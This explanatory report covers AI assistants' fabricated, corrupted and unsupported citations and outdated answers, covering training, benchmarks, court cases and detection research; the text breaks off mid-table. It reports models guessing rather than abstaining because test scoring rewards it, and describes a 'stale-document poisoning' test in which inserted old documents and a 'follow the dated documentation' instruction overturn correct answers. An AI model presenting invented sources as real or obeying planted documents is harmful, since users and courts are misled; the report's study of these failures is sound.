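# Fabricated citations and outdated information from AI assistants: harms, liability and safeguards

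## What are fabricated citations and outdated answers, and who is involved when an assistant gives one?

Fabricated citations and outdated answers are two kinds of error made by AI assistants, products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer questions in ordinary language. A fabricated citation is a reference to a paper, court case or other document that does not exist. An outdated answer was once correct but no longer is, such as last year's tax threshold or a returns policy that the shop has since withdrawn. Both are written as fluently as a correct answer. People often call both "hallucinations", the usual word for plausible but false statements that a model presents as fact. But they have different causes, and a check that catches one will usually miss the other.

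### How an assistant produces an answer

Every assistant runs on a large language model, a program that continues text. The model uses the conversation so far to compute a probability for every word or part of a word that could come next. The software picks one of the more likely options, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers first feed the model billions or trillions of examples and adjust the strength of its internal connections when its predictions are wrong. They then refine it, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answer that people prefer.

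Training gives an AI assistant a very large set of numbers rather than a catalogue of documents to consult, so it generates a reference the same way it generates any other phrase, by producing a likely surname, year and title. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, states that public chatbots "do not provide answers from authoritative databases" and that the most likely combination of words "is not necessarily the most accurate answer".

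A model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. This date can fall well before the product's release. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) list both dates for three chatbots they tested on medical questions in July 2026. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, more than a year after its cutoff at the end of January 2025. For Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, the gap was about five months.

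A model's announced cutoff date is also less precise than it looks. *Dated Data* (2024) estimated cutoffs separately for individual resources such as Wikipedia and found that they often differed drastically from the announced date, partly because new web crawls contain a lot of old material. It gives the example of a person who asks for tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, when the model's version of the tax code dates from 2022. Asking the assistant for its cutoff doesn't help much. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reported that Claude 3 Opus gave 2021 where its developer gave August 2023, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024 where its developer gave January 2025.

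The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software around the model searches the web or a company's own files when a user asks a question, then adds what it finds to the text that the model continues. This brings in newer material, but the model still composes the answer piece by piece. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected directly to a bibliographic database may still fabricate or corrupt details while it processes the search results.

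In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three models with web search for the bibliographic details of 931 real papers. Only about half of the 2,793 resulting records were correct in every field. The models got 92.7% of the fields right for highly cited papers from 2010 to 2022, but only 65% for papers from 2025 and 2026. The gap suggests that search does not fully make up for the models' training cutoff, though part of the drop is probably because search engines had not yet indexed the newest papers well.

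### Developer, deployer, user and third party

Northwick Cycles, an invented company, sells electric bikes and has an assistant on its website. It pays an AI company for access to a model and supplies its own instructions and product pages. The AI company is the developer, the organisation that trains the model. Northwick is the deployer, the organisation that offers the assistant to its customers, its staff or the public. Dana, who asks the assistant about a battery, is the user. An affected third party is anyone else who bears the consequences of the reply, such as Lena Holm, a battery researcher credited with a paper she never wrote, or a friend to whom Dana forwards the advice. In a lawsuit, it could be the opponent who has to search for cases that do not exist.

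The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same arrangement, in which one company designs a customer service chatbot that runs on another company's system. Sometimes a single organisation fills two of the roles. OpenAI, for example, both trained and deployed ChatGPT. When the roles are separate, the developer and the deployer control different sources of error, and Dana doesn't see the decisions either one makes. The developer decides what goes into training and when it stops. The deployer decides which documents the assistant can draw on and whether anyone keeps them current.

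European Union law defines these roles differently. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the AI Act's definitions, defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A lawyer who drafts a brief with ChatGPT, ordinarily called a user, is therefore a deployer under the Act. A "provider" includes developers and companies that have a system developed and put it into service under their own name, so Northwick might well be one.

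### Six ways for an answer to go wrong

Dana asks how to store a battery over the winter and what the warranty covers. In this example, Holm has published one paper on battery storage, in 2019. She kept batteries at room temperature for six months and found that fully charged ones lost more capacity than half-charged ones. The shop, Northwick, cut its battery warranty from three years to two in March 2026.

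| Error | What the reply to Dana contains | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Fabricated citation**: the work does not exist | A 2021 paper by Marsh and Oyelaran, *Winter Care of Lithium Cells*. Nobody wrote it. | Searching a catalogue or database |
| **Corrupted citation**: a real work with wrong details | Holm's paper, with the year 2016 and a co-author she never had | Comparing each detail with the catalogue record |
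| **Unsupported citation**: a real work that does not back the claim | Holm's paper, every detail right, as proof that cold ruins batteries. She never tested cold. | Reading the paper |
| **False quotation**: words that the real source does not contain | A sentence in quotation marks under Holm's name that is not in her paper | Searching the full text for the words |
| **Outdated answer**: correct once, wrong now | A three-year battery warranty | Knowing about the change in March 2026 |
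| **Invented company policy**: a rule the company never had | A free loan battery during repairs. Northwick has never offered one. | Northwick's own records or staff |

A single document can contain several of these errors. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions, sorts errors in legal filings under headings that include fabricated material, false quotations and misrepresented sources, and one entry may fall under all three. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a September 2025 California appeal available on FindLaw, one lawyer's briefs contained fabricated quotations, real cases that did not discuss the topic, and a few cases that did not exist. The lawyer had used AI tools to draft the briefs and had not read the cases.

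### Why one check does not catch them all

Bibliographic details are among the easiest parts of a model's output to verify. A DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to an article, either leads to the right paper or does not, as Rao and Callison-Burch point out. For court cases, the Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs* suggests searching separately for the case name and for the volume and page number. Both searches are worth doing because a match on only one can mislead. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the legal database Lexis recognises a type of false authority in which an invented case name is paired with the real citation number of an unrelated case. Lexis and its rival Westlaw have both occasionally linked an invented case to the real one with the same number, so a reader who clicked the link would find a genuine judgment.

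The line between a corrupted citation and a fabricated one is partly a matter of convention, especially when the year, the journal and half the authors are wrong. Liu, Jin and colleagues counted a reference as real if the remaining details pointed clearly to one study. By that rule, they found 232 references with wrong details among 7,676, and another 23, all from Claude, that matched no publication. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for tools that verify references, uses "hallucinated" for real references with an altered title, author list or other field. A similarly wide definition would raise the count for the same three chatbots from 23 to about 255. The hallucination rates for citations that Rao and Callison-Burch collect from earlier work range from 14% to 95%, but such rates mean little without knowing what the researchers counted.

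Every detail in the reference of an unsupported citation is right, so somebody has to open the source to find the problem, because a catalogue won't reveal it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, divide incorrect citations of real work into nine categories. Some errors, such as a changed number, are easy to find by comparing the citation with the source. Others can only be found by understanding the passage, such as when a finding about Twitter is presented as a finding about all social media, or when the source supports one half of a sentence but doesn't address the other. Even researchers who had helped to build the categories did not always agree on which one applied. Their agreement on two samples was 0.76 and 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

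People misreported sources long before language models existed. Jergas's 2015 review of the medical literature, which Liu, Zhou and colleagues cite, estimated that about a quarter of citations misreported their source in some way and that 11.9% did so seriously, though estimates from individual studies ranged from under 7% to over 80%. An unsupported citation is therefore weak evidence that a machine wrote the text.

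An outdated answer can pass all of these tests. Suppose the reply to Dana links to a copy of Northwick's own warranty page from 2024. The page is real, the link works, and the text does promise three years. Only someone who knows about the change in March 2026, or who looks for a newer version, would notice the problem. A bicycle shop's customers have no tool for checking this, but lawyers can use a citator, an index of how later courts have treated a decision. The Texas State Law Library passes on the advice to use one to make sure that a case is "still good law". Lawyers need this check because, as the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary cautions, the law in chatbots' answers often relies heavily on American and historic material.

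The outdated warranty and the made-up loan battery look the same to Dana, because she asked the shop and its assistant gave her both answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay its customer after a similar exchange. Northwick has to fix the two errors differently. The warranty error means that either somebody left an old page where the assistant could find it or the model reproduced training data from before March 2026. Updating the files would not fix the loan battery error, because no file ever mentioned a loan battery.

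### Why a false reference does more damage than an ordinary mistake

A reference ordinarily means that the writer found the document and looked at it, and readers rely on that instead of checking for themselves. A model can produce text that looks like a reference even when nobody has looked at a document, and the reader can't tell this from the page.

Citations may add less trust to an answer when readers check them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, a 2025 paper, describes an experiment in which participants rated their trust in a chatbot's answers, some of which carried randomly chosen citations. Participants who checked the citations reported less trust. When they checked random citations, their average rating was 7.55, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without citations. The comparison rests on only 193 checked questions, and people who already had doubts may have been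 more likely to check, so it does not show that checking lowers trust. The result does fit the theory behind the experiment, which treats trust as the absence of monitoring.

References also come in a form designed for reuse, so a wrong one spreads more easily than a wrong remark in a chat window, which mostly stays there. When Dana's article on bike maintenance includes a wrong reference, the next writer copies it from her list, and databases collect it from both articles. Rao and Callison-Burch describe the same process in science, where wrong references pass from manuscripts into reference lists and then into the analyses that count citations.

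In 2023, the judge in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case in which lawyers had relied on decisions invented by ChatGPT, attached one of the fake decisions to the ruling as an exhibit, with a watermark telling readers not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis still loaded the fake's full text and turned its citations into links, which led to other fake cases. Within a few days, the companies replaced the text with an image. The correction held, and by June 2026 other courts had cited the ruling 289 times by Lexis's count, while only one had cited the fake, in a decision about disciplining a lawyer. But this fake was famous, carried a warning from the start, and had two large publishers to correct it, unlike an invented paper in an ordinary reference list.

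## Why do language models invent references instead of saying they do not know?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a mathematical account of why a model so often invents a title and a year when it could just as easily say "I don't know". They argue that the first phase of training leaves a model prone to false details, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper. *Nature* published a revised version online in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

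### Why training leaves false details behind

In pretraining, the first phase of training, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. False statements in that text are an obvious source of error. To show that errors would arise even without them, Kalai and colleagues assume that every training sentence is true.

Their proof links writing true statements to recognising them. Suppose somebody mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of plausible false ones, picked at random, and wants them sorted. Any language model can do the sorting, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Statements above a certain probability go on the "valid" pile and the rest go on the "error" pile. The cut-off is 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. The theorem then reads:

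rate of false statements when writing ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes when sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, usually far smaller than E. The last term, δ, measures the overall error in the model's probabilities as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the share of the training text that they make up. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

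The factor of 2 comes from the way the piles are mixed. Each false statement makes up 1/(2E) of the mixture, but if it lands on the "valid" pile, the model writes it with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as much. True statements on the "error" pile also matter, because the model gives everything below the cut-off about as much total probability as the training text does, and most of that goes to false statements, which vastly outnumber true ones there.

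For example, each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, and nothing in a name indicates the date. When birthdays never appear in the training text, a model sorting right dates from wrong ones makes mistakes close to half the time. By the formula, its rate of false statements is then close to 100%. Spelling follows regular patterns, so models sort right spellings from wrong ones well and rarely misspell.

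Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much a sample leaves out from the things that appear in it only once. If a birdwatcher's first hundred sightings include twenty species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Kalai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to facts. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, so the minimum error rate for them is zero, and models rarely get them wrong. They also prove that a model with well-calibrated probabilities can have an error rate close to this minimum.

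### From birthdays to references

Some details in a reference are arbitrary and have to be learned case by case. Nobody could work out from the title of Lena Holm's battery paper that it came out in 2019, or in which volume. But the format of references is regular, so a model can learn to write perfectly formatted references without having learned the details that belong in them.

Facts that appear only once in the training data probably don't explain most invented references. Kalai and colleagues point out in the *Nature* version that authors publicise their work, so a paper tends to appear on a personal page, in a CV and in other papers' reference lists. Few references should therefore turn up only once. They suggest that the model itself could be the cause, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They compare this to counting letters, which models sometimes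 get wrong even when the word is in the prompt, because models process text in chunks rather than letter by letter. They offer no experiment on references to support this explanation.

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about research papers with fewer than 50 citations and artworks by lesser-known artists, then asked the same questions about made-up papers and artworks. The models were more likely to decline to answer about the made-up items. The researchers suspect that an obscure paper leaves a few traces in the training text, enough to give a guess some chance of being right, while a made-up one leaves none. If so, the risk of fabrication is greatest for real but little-known work, which is often what people need help finding.

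### Why scoring rewards a guess

Developers could teach a model to say it does not know when they train it further after pretraining. Many techniques for this exist, and some work well. But developers also use scores on standard tests to choose between versions of a model, and most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, guessing averages 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so abstaining scores higher. In general, if a wrong answer loses L points, guessing scores higher on average only when the chance of being right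 is above L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three and 90% for nine.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench's grading scale could rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing false statements.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the effect with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two rows below show the paper's figures with penalties applied.

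| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Abstained | 1 | 52 |
| Score if an error costs 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score if an error costs 3 | −201 | −56 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, even though it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison for the *Nature* version, they also told the models that only correct answers would count. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, and its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. So the newer model's error rate had been low mostly because it abstained instead of guessing, and an instruction was enough to make it guess again.

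"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each test question, so that the model can take it into account when deciding whether to answer. The paper recommends doing this in the main tests that developers already compete on, arguing that a separate hallucination test would carry little weight against all the others.

### Objections to the theory

The theorem's bound applies to a pretrained model whose probabilities match its training text, and later training can deliberately break that match. The theorem therefore does not prove that assistants will always make things up. A program that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and OpenAI lists "hallucinations are inevitable" among the misconceptions it wants to correct. The theorem is also limited in what it can explain about the finished assistants people use. For those,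 the explanation rests on the argument about scoring, which describes how developers behave and has no comparable proof.

Another objection is that better models and web search will solve the problem by getting everything right. OpenAI replies that accuracy can never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. That is true of an unlisted birthday, but a catalogue search can usually settle whether a paper exists, so the reply is weaker for references.

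It is also unclear how much new scoring would change. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, and the safeguard replaced the answer with an abstention if the two didn't agree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered all four models' scores, with Gemini's accuracy falling from 71% to 61%. When the question stated the scoring rule, it improved every model's score. This is good evidence that ordinary tests discourage a useful precaution. But nobody retrained a model on the new scoring, so the experiment can't show that adopting it would make assistants more cautious.

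The paper also acknowledges that real users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be. A student looking for leads and a lawyer about to file a brief might type the same request, but a wrong reference would harm the lawyer far more. A company can make its assistant more or less ready to abstain, but it has to pick a level without knowing who is asking. The division into right, wrong and abstained is also deliberately simple, and a reference with the right title but the wrong year doesn't fit neatly into any of the three.

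### How often models guess in late 2026

Some tests do penalise errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built one, AA-Omniscience, at the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 difficult short-answer questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models can't search, and they are told that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

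The test also produces a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including those where it abstained. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current results page, uses this definition. A model can therefore have a higher rate than another even if it gives fewer wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets 8 wrong and abstains on 2. Its rate is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Another gets 10 right and 18 wrong and abstains on 72. Its rate is 18 out of 90, or 20%.

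Scores have risen steeply. In November 2025 the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8, and only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero. In late 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67, on a version of the test from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. It is the most knowledgeable model on the test, with 79% of questions answered correctly, but its net score means that it answers about 12% wrongly. Its hallucination rate is therefore roughly 57%, which is the share of cases where it gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. The lowest rate on the page is 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon.

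A low rate is little evidence of how much a model knows. On the version before October 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%.

Results for the previous Claude release show how the penalty for wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but that its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. It gave about 24 wrong answers per hundred questions, up from 22, which left the two models with the same net score. The newer model would have ranked higher on a test that counted only right answers, and lower on one that deducted three points per error.

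### Citations that exist but don't support the claim

HalluHard, a test by Fan and colleagues, requires models to give sources as well as facts, while AA-Omniscience requires only facts. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines and 200 on coding. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and every request includes an instruction to cite sources. An automated judge then breaks the replies into single claims, searches for each cited source, and reads the full text where it can, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support the claim. For coding, a whole reply fails if it uses a software package or function that doesn't exist.

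The published scores date from February 2026, and the leading developers have released stronger models since. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it, the best result in the test. Search lowered the rate for GPT-5.2 in its "thinking" mode from 53.8% to 38.2%. On legal questions, however, GPT-5.2's rate was higher with search (35.6%) than without it (33.5%).

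The averages hide a large difference between the two kinds of failure. These are the rates for research questions:

| Model | Source missing or wrongly described | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed most of the fabricated and corrupted citations. Unsupported citations remained common, partly because the models often couldn't open the PDFs that their searches found. The second column is also less certain, because the automated judge was less reliable at checking support. On about 120 claims that two postgraduate students checked by hand, its verdicts matched theirs 97.0% of the time on whether the source was right, but 87.9% on whether it supported the claim.

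Long conversations make the problem worse in fields with citations. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first reply reappeared in later replies, probably because the model builds on its own earlier mistakes.

### What happens when researchers ask for a reading list

Audits test references more directly, by asking a model for a list and looking up every item. In 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. They found that GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%, according to Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026).

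Naser's own audit covered ten models from seven developers, all working without search, and checked 69,557 references against three scholarly databases. The share without a close match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Naser left out the largest models and those that specialise in reasoning, so the results describe cheaper, small and mid-sized models.

References "without a close match" probably include many real and garbled ones as well as inventions. The matching program scores each reference out of 100, based mostly on the words in its title, and accepts it at 80. If the threshold is lowered to 65, the unmatched share falls to between 9.3% and 23.8%. The lower threshold seems fair, because an automated web search confirmed 71 of 75 references that scored between 65 and 80. Of all the references unmatched at 80, 58.3% fell in that band and were probably real,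 31% looked like garbled versions of real titles, and only 6.0% resembled nothing in the databases. Inventions would then make up about 2.5% of the whole collection. The true figure may be higher, since a made-up title built from a field's stock phrases will resemble some real title by chance. Still, the pattern suggests that corrupted citations are more common than fabricated ones, which fits the idea that models store references imperfectly.

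The headline rates may be too low in another respect. When Naser asked for recent work, 74.1% of the references had no close match, compared with 55.0% for "seminal" work. Both are well above the overall rate of about 42%, presumably because that rate includes tasks in which the models only had to choose papers from a supplied list. The rate also varied by subject: it was 26.6% for AI and language processing, which take up a large part of the web, and 50.1% for structural engineering, where much of the literature requires a subscription.

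Newer models were not always better. OpenAI's small model improved from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, but Anthropic's worsened from 48.8% with Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% with Haiku 4.5.

Naser told the models in a comparison group not to cite any papers, and none of their 3,030 replies contained a citation. Naser also concludes from this that models invent references only when somebody asks for them. The result shows that the models followed the instruction, but not what they would do without it.

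### Why one model can have four different rates

Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in all three tests:

| Test | What the model had to do | What the rate counts | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, November 2025 | Answer short questions, or abstain if unsure | Wrong answers, out of all questions not answered correctly | 26% |
| HalluHard | Hold a three-turn conversation and cite sources | Claims with a wrong or unsupportive source, and faulty coding replies | 79.5% |
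| Naser, strict matching | List papers on a topic, or choose from a list | References without a close match | 56.8% |
| Naser, looser matching | The same | References without even a rough match | 22.8% |

These numbers don't contradict each other, because each is a share of something different. The gap between models also varies from test to test. GPT-5-mini did far better than Haiku 4.5 in the audit, at 11.4% against 56.8%, but only slightly better on HalluHard, at 75.9% against 79.5%. In the medical study by Liu, Jin and colleagues, which used newer and larger models, only 0.3% of the references matched no publication.

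The instructions also differed. On AA-Omniscience, Haiku 4.5 was told that abstaining was better than giving a wrong answer. It answered 16% of the questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, and mostly abstained on the rest. For the open requests, Naser told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to "list at least 8 papers", so a model that could recall only five could not follow both instructions.

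## Why do assistants give outdated answers even when they can search, and how often?

The old three-year warranty in Northwick's reply to Dana could come from the model's training or from an outdated page the assistant retrieved. A search could have corrected an error from training, but retrieving an outdated page can introduce an error even when the model would have answered correctly on its own.

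The first cause remains when an assistant can search but doesn't. Some systems search for every question, but others search only when the model seems unsure. *LLMLagBench* warns that a model may fail to recognise that a question depends on the date. It gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was asked whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. Nothing in the question hinted at a recent change, and the model answered from outdated American standards, which allow more lead. It did not mention that the EU had made 15 micrograms its limit in February 2024.

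### Why a cutoff is more like a slope than a line

LLMLagBench estimates a model's cutoff from its answers to questions about the news. The researchers chose questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the news came out, such as when an actor died. The 1,713 questions cover events from 2021 to 2025, with roughly seven for each week. A second model graded each answer from 0 to 2, and a statistical program searched for dates when the average score dropped. A model with a single clean cutoff would show one steep drop.

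Grok 4 comes close to that. Its average stays near 1.7 until late 2024 and then falls quickly, while the share of questions it declines to answer rises from 6.5% to 77%. Claude Sonnet 4 has two drops, almost two years apart:

| Date of the event | Average score, out of 2 | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% |
| February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% |
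| After December 2024 | 0.05 | 95.1% |

Anthropic gives January 2025 as this model's cutoff, which fits the second drop. But the model already had less information about the two years before that date than about earlier years.

The researchers suggest that the first drop marks the end of one stage of training, after which the developer added a smaller amount of newer text. Their own results give some reason to doubt this, because at least eleven models from nine developers have their first drop on either 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have finished a stage of training in the same week, so the questions may get harder from that point. The later drops differ from model to model, so they are better evidence about training. Some decline before the cutoff would make sense in any case, because people keep writing about an event for years, and a model trained soon afterwards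 can learn only from the first reports.

Models also differ in how often they decline questions past their cutoff. OpenAI gives July 2024 as the cutoff for its open model GPT-OSS-120B, but the test found a drop in September 2023. For questions after that date, the model declined only 32.2%, despite instructions to write "I don't know" when it didn't know, and its average score was 0.19. After its last drop, Google's Gemma 3 declined 46.1% of questions in the 27-billion-parameter version but only 12.6% in the 4-billion version. A small model may therefore have less information about recent events and yet be more likely to answer questions about them.

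### Why confidence does not reveal an outdated answer

When a model makes up a name, it may have several candidates with similar probabilities, and software can sometimes detect that uncertainty. But an outdated name may have appeared in thousands of the model's training texts, all correct at the time, so the model can give it a high probability.

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested whether anything inside a model indicates that a fact has changed. They took the dated histories of 1,342 facts about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies from Wikidata, an open database. From these they wrote 3,511 questions, each about a particular year, and put them to six open models with training cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. A fact counted as changed for a model if whoever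 held the position at the model's cutoff no longer held it in April 2026. For example, when asked who coached the football club PSG in 2026, Llama 2 named Tuchel instead of Luis Enrique.

The researchers then built a probe, a simple program that reads the numbers inside a model as it begins its answer and turns them into a score for how likely the fact is to have changed. They trained it on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%. They used only questions about years after each model's cutoff, to keep the probe from relying on the year in the question.

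The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Chance gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The probe averaged 0.87, ranging from 0.80 to 0.93 depending on the model. Existing methods based on uncertainty, correctness or the consistency of repeated answers averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, which is close to chance.

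Those methods fail because a model can be as certain of an outdated answer as of a correct one. Elbadry and colleagues examined answers naming someone who had already left the post before the model's cutoff. A filter that flagged roughly the most uncertain fifth of answers missed 55% of these outdated ones. In 31% of cases, the model was more certain of the outdated name than it typically was of a correct one.

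It may seem odd that a model could contain any sign of a change that happened after its training. One explanation is that it has learned how often such posts change hands. The researchers tested this with a formula that uses no information from inside the model:

chance of a change = 1 − e^(−ρt)

Here ρ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff, and t is the number of years since. A club that replaces its coach every two years has a ρ of 0.5, so two years after the cutoff the formula gives 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. This estimate reached an AUROC of 0.709, better than any method based on uncertainty or correctness. The probe reached 0.905 on the same questions, so it must be using more than past turnover. Its AUROC was 0.945 for facts that often appear with a date in a large collection of training text, and 0.782 for facts that rarely do.

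A second probe distinguished these outdated names from names that matched nobody in the recorded history, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.99. Some of the unmatched names may be real people missing from Wikidata. Still, the result supports treating outdated and invented answers as separate errors, because the models' internal states differ even when their outputs look the same.

A probe could help an assistant decide when to search. If 200 of an assistant's 1,000 answers are outdated and it can check only 200, checking at random would find about 40 of the outdated ones. In the researchers' simulation, checking the answers whose first word was most uncertain found 45% of the outdated ones (90 in this example). The turnover formula found 49% (98), and the probe found 63% (126). In a separate comparison with published methods for deciding when to search, the probe found 66% of the errors caused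 by changed facts, and the best alternative found 34%.

These results come from models with at most 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones behind leading assistants. Most of the tests cover facts with a single holder at a time, which are simpler than a tax rule with exceptions. Using a probe requires access to the model's internal numbers, so Northwick, which rents its model from another company, would have to rely on the developer. The simulation also assumed that every check returned the right answer, which a real search may not do.

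### Medical advice that has since changed

Medicine gives a harder test, because guidance often changes without anybody leaving a post. Doctors once gave vitamin D with calcium routinely to prevent fractures, for example, and official bodies later withdrew or narrowed the advice. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested 12 models on reversals like this one, without giving them any documents. On 33 reversals from years before the models' release, every model answered at least 88% correctly, and eight got all of them right. On recent reversals all twelve did worse:

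| Model | Older reversals | Recent reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 90% |

The difference was statistically significant for ten of the twelve models. The two sets contain different questions, so the recent questions could also be harder for other reasons. The percentages are for correct answers only, and the other answers include unclear replies as well as the old advice.

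GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested separately, answered 92% to 100% of questions correctly without documents, depending on the field. A strong recent model may therefore have little outdated knowledge of this kind, but an old document can still lead it to a wrong answer.

### How an old document overturns a right answer

Ahmed and colleagues call this second error "stale-document poisoning". The name comes from attacks in which somebody plants false documents for a model to find, but here the documents are genuine and were once correct. The benchmark has 317 reversals: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. Each reversal has a current answer and an old one, each supported by a short document based on an official source with a date.

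One of the paper's examples of a reversal comes from American law. For four decades, under the Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision, courts deferred to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The court ended this in 2024 with *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. As an illustration, the test could run like this:

1. The researchers ask whether a court must defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The model correctly answers no.
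2. They ask again, but put a line above the question that presents itself as retrieved documentation from 2019 and gives the *Chevron* rule.
3. The model now answers yes. It had the right answer and lost it, so this counts as poisoning.

If the model had answered yes in the first step, the researchers would have excluded the question. Llama 3.1 would probably have answered yes, because its training data ends in December 2023, before the court's decision. The poisoning rate is therefore the number of answers that the old document turned wrong, divided by the number that the model got right without it. This excludes errors caused by the model's own outdated knowledge.

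The researchers used medical questions to test how much the wording of the prompt matters. When the prompt included a plain line giving the year and the old advice, Llama-3.1-8B lost 16 of 53 correct answers (30%) and Qwen2.5-7B lost 19 of 51 (37%). When the researchers added an instruction to use the documentation and, "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation", each model lost another 19 answers and recovered none, which raised the rates to 66% and 75%. Calling the document the "most current" one, without the instruction, raised Qwen's rate to 61% but made no clear difference to Llama's.

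The two higher figures partly measure instruction-following, since a model told to follow the document is doing what the prompt asked when it repeats the old rule. The 30% and 37% are better evidence that models rely too readily on old documents. But the higher figures may be closer to what happens with a company's assistant, because a business like Northwick has good reason to tell its assistant to follow the shop's own pages over anything the model learned elsewhere.

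The rates also vary by field. This table shows the share of correct answers that each model lost when it had the instruction to follow the document:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

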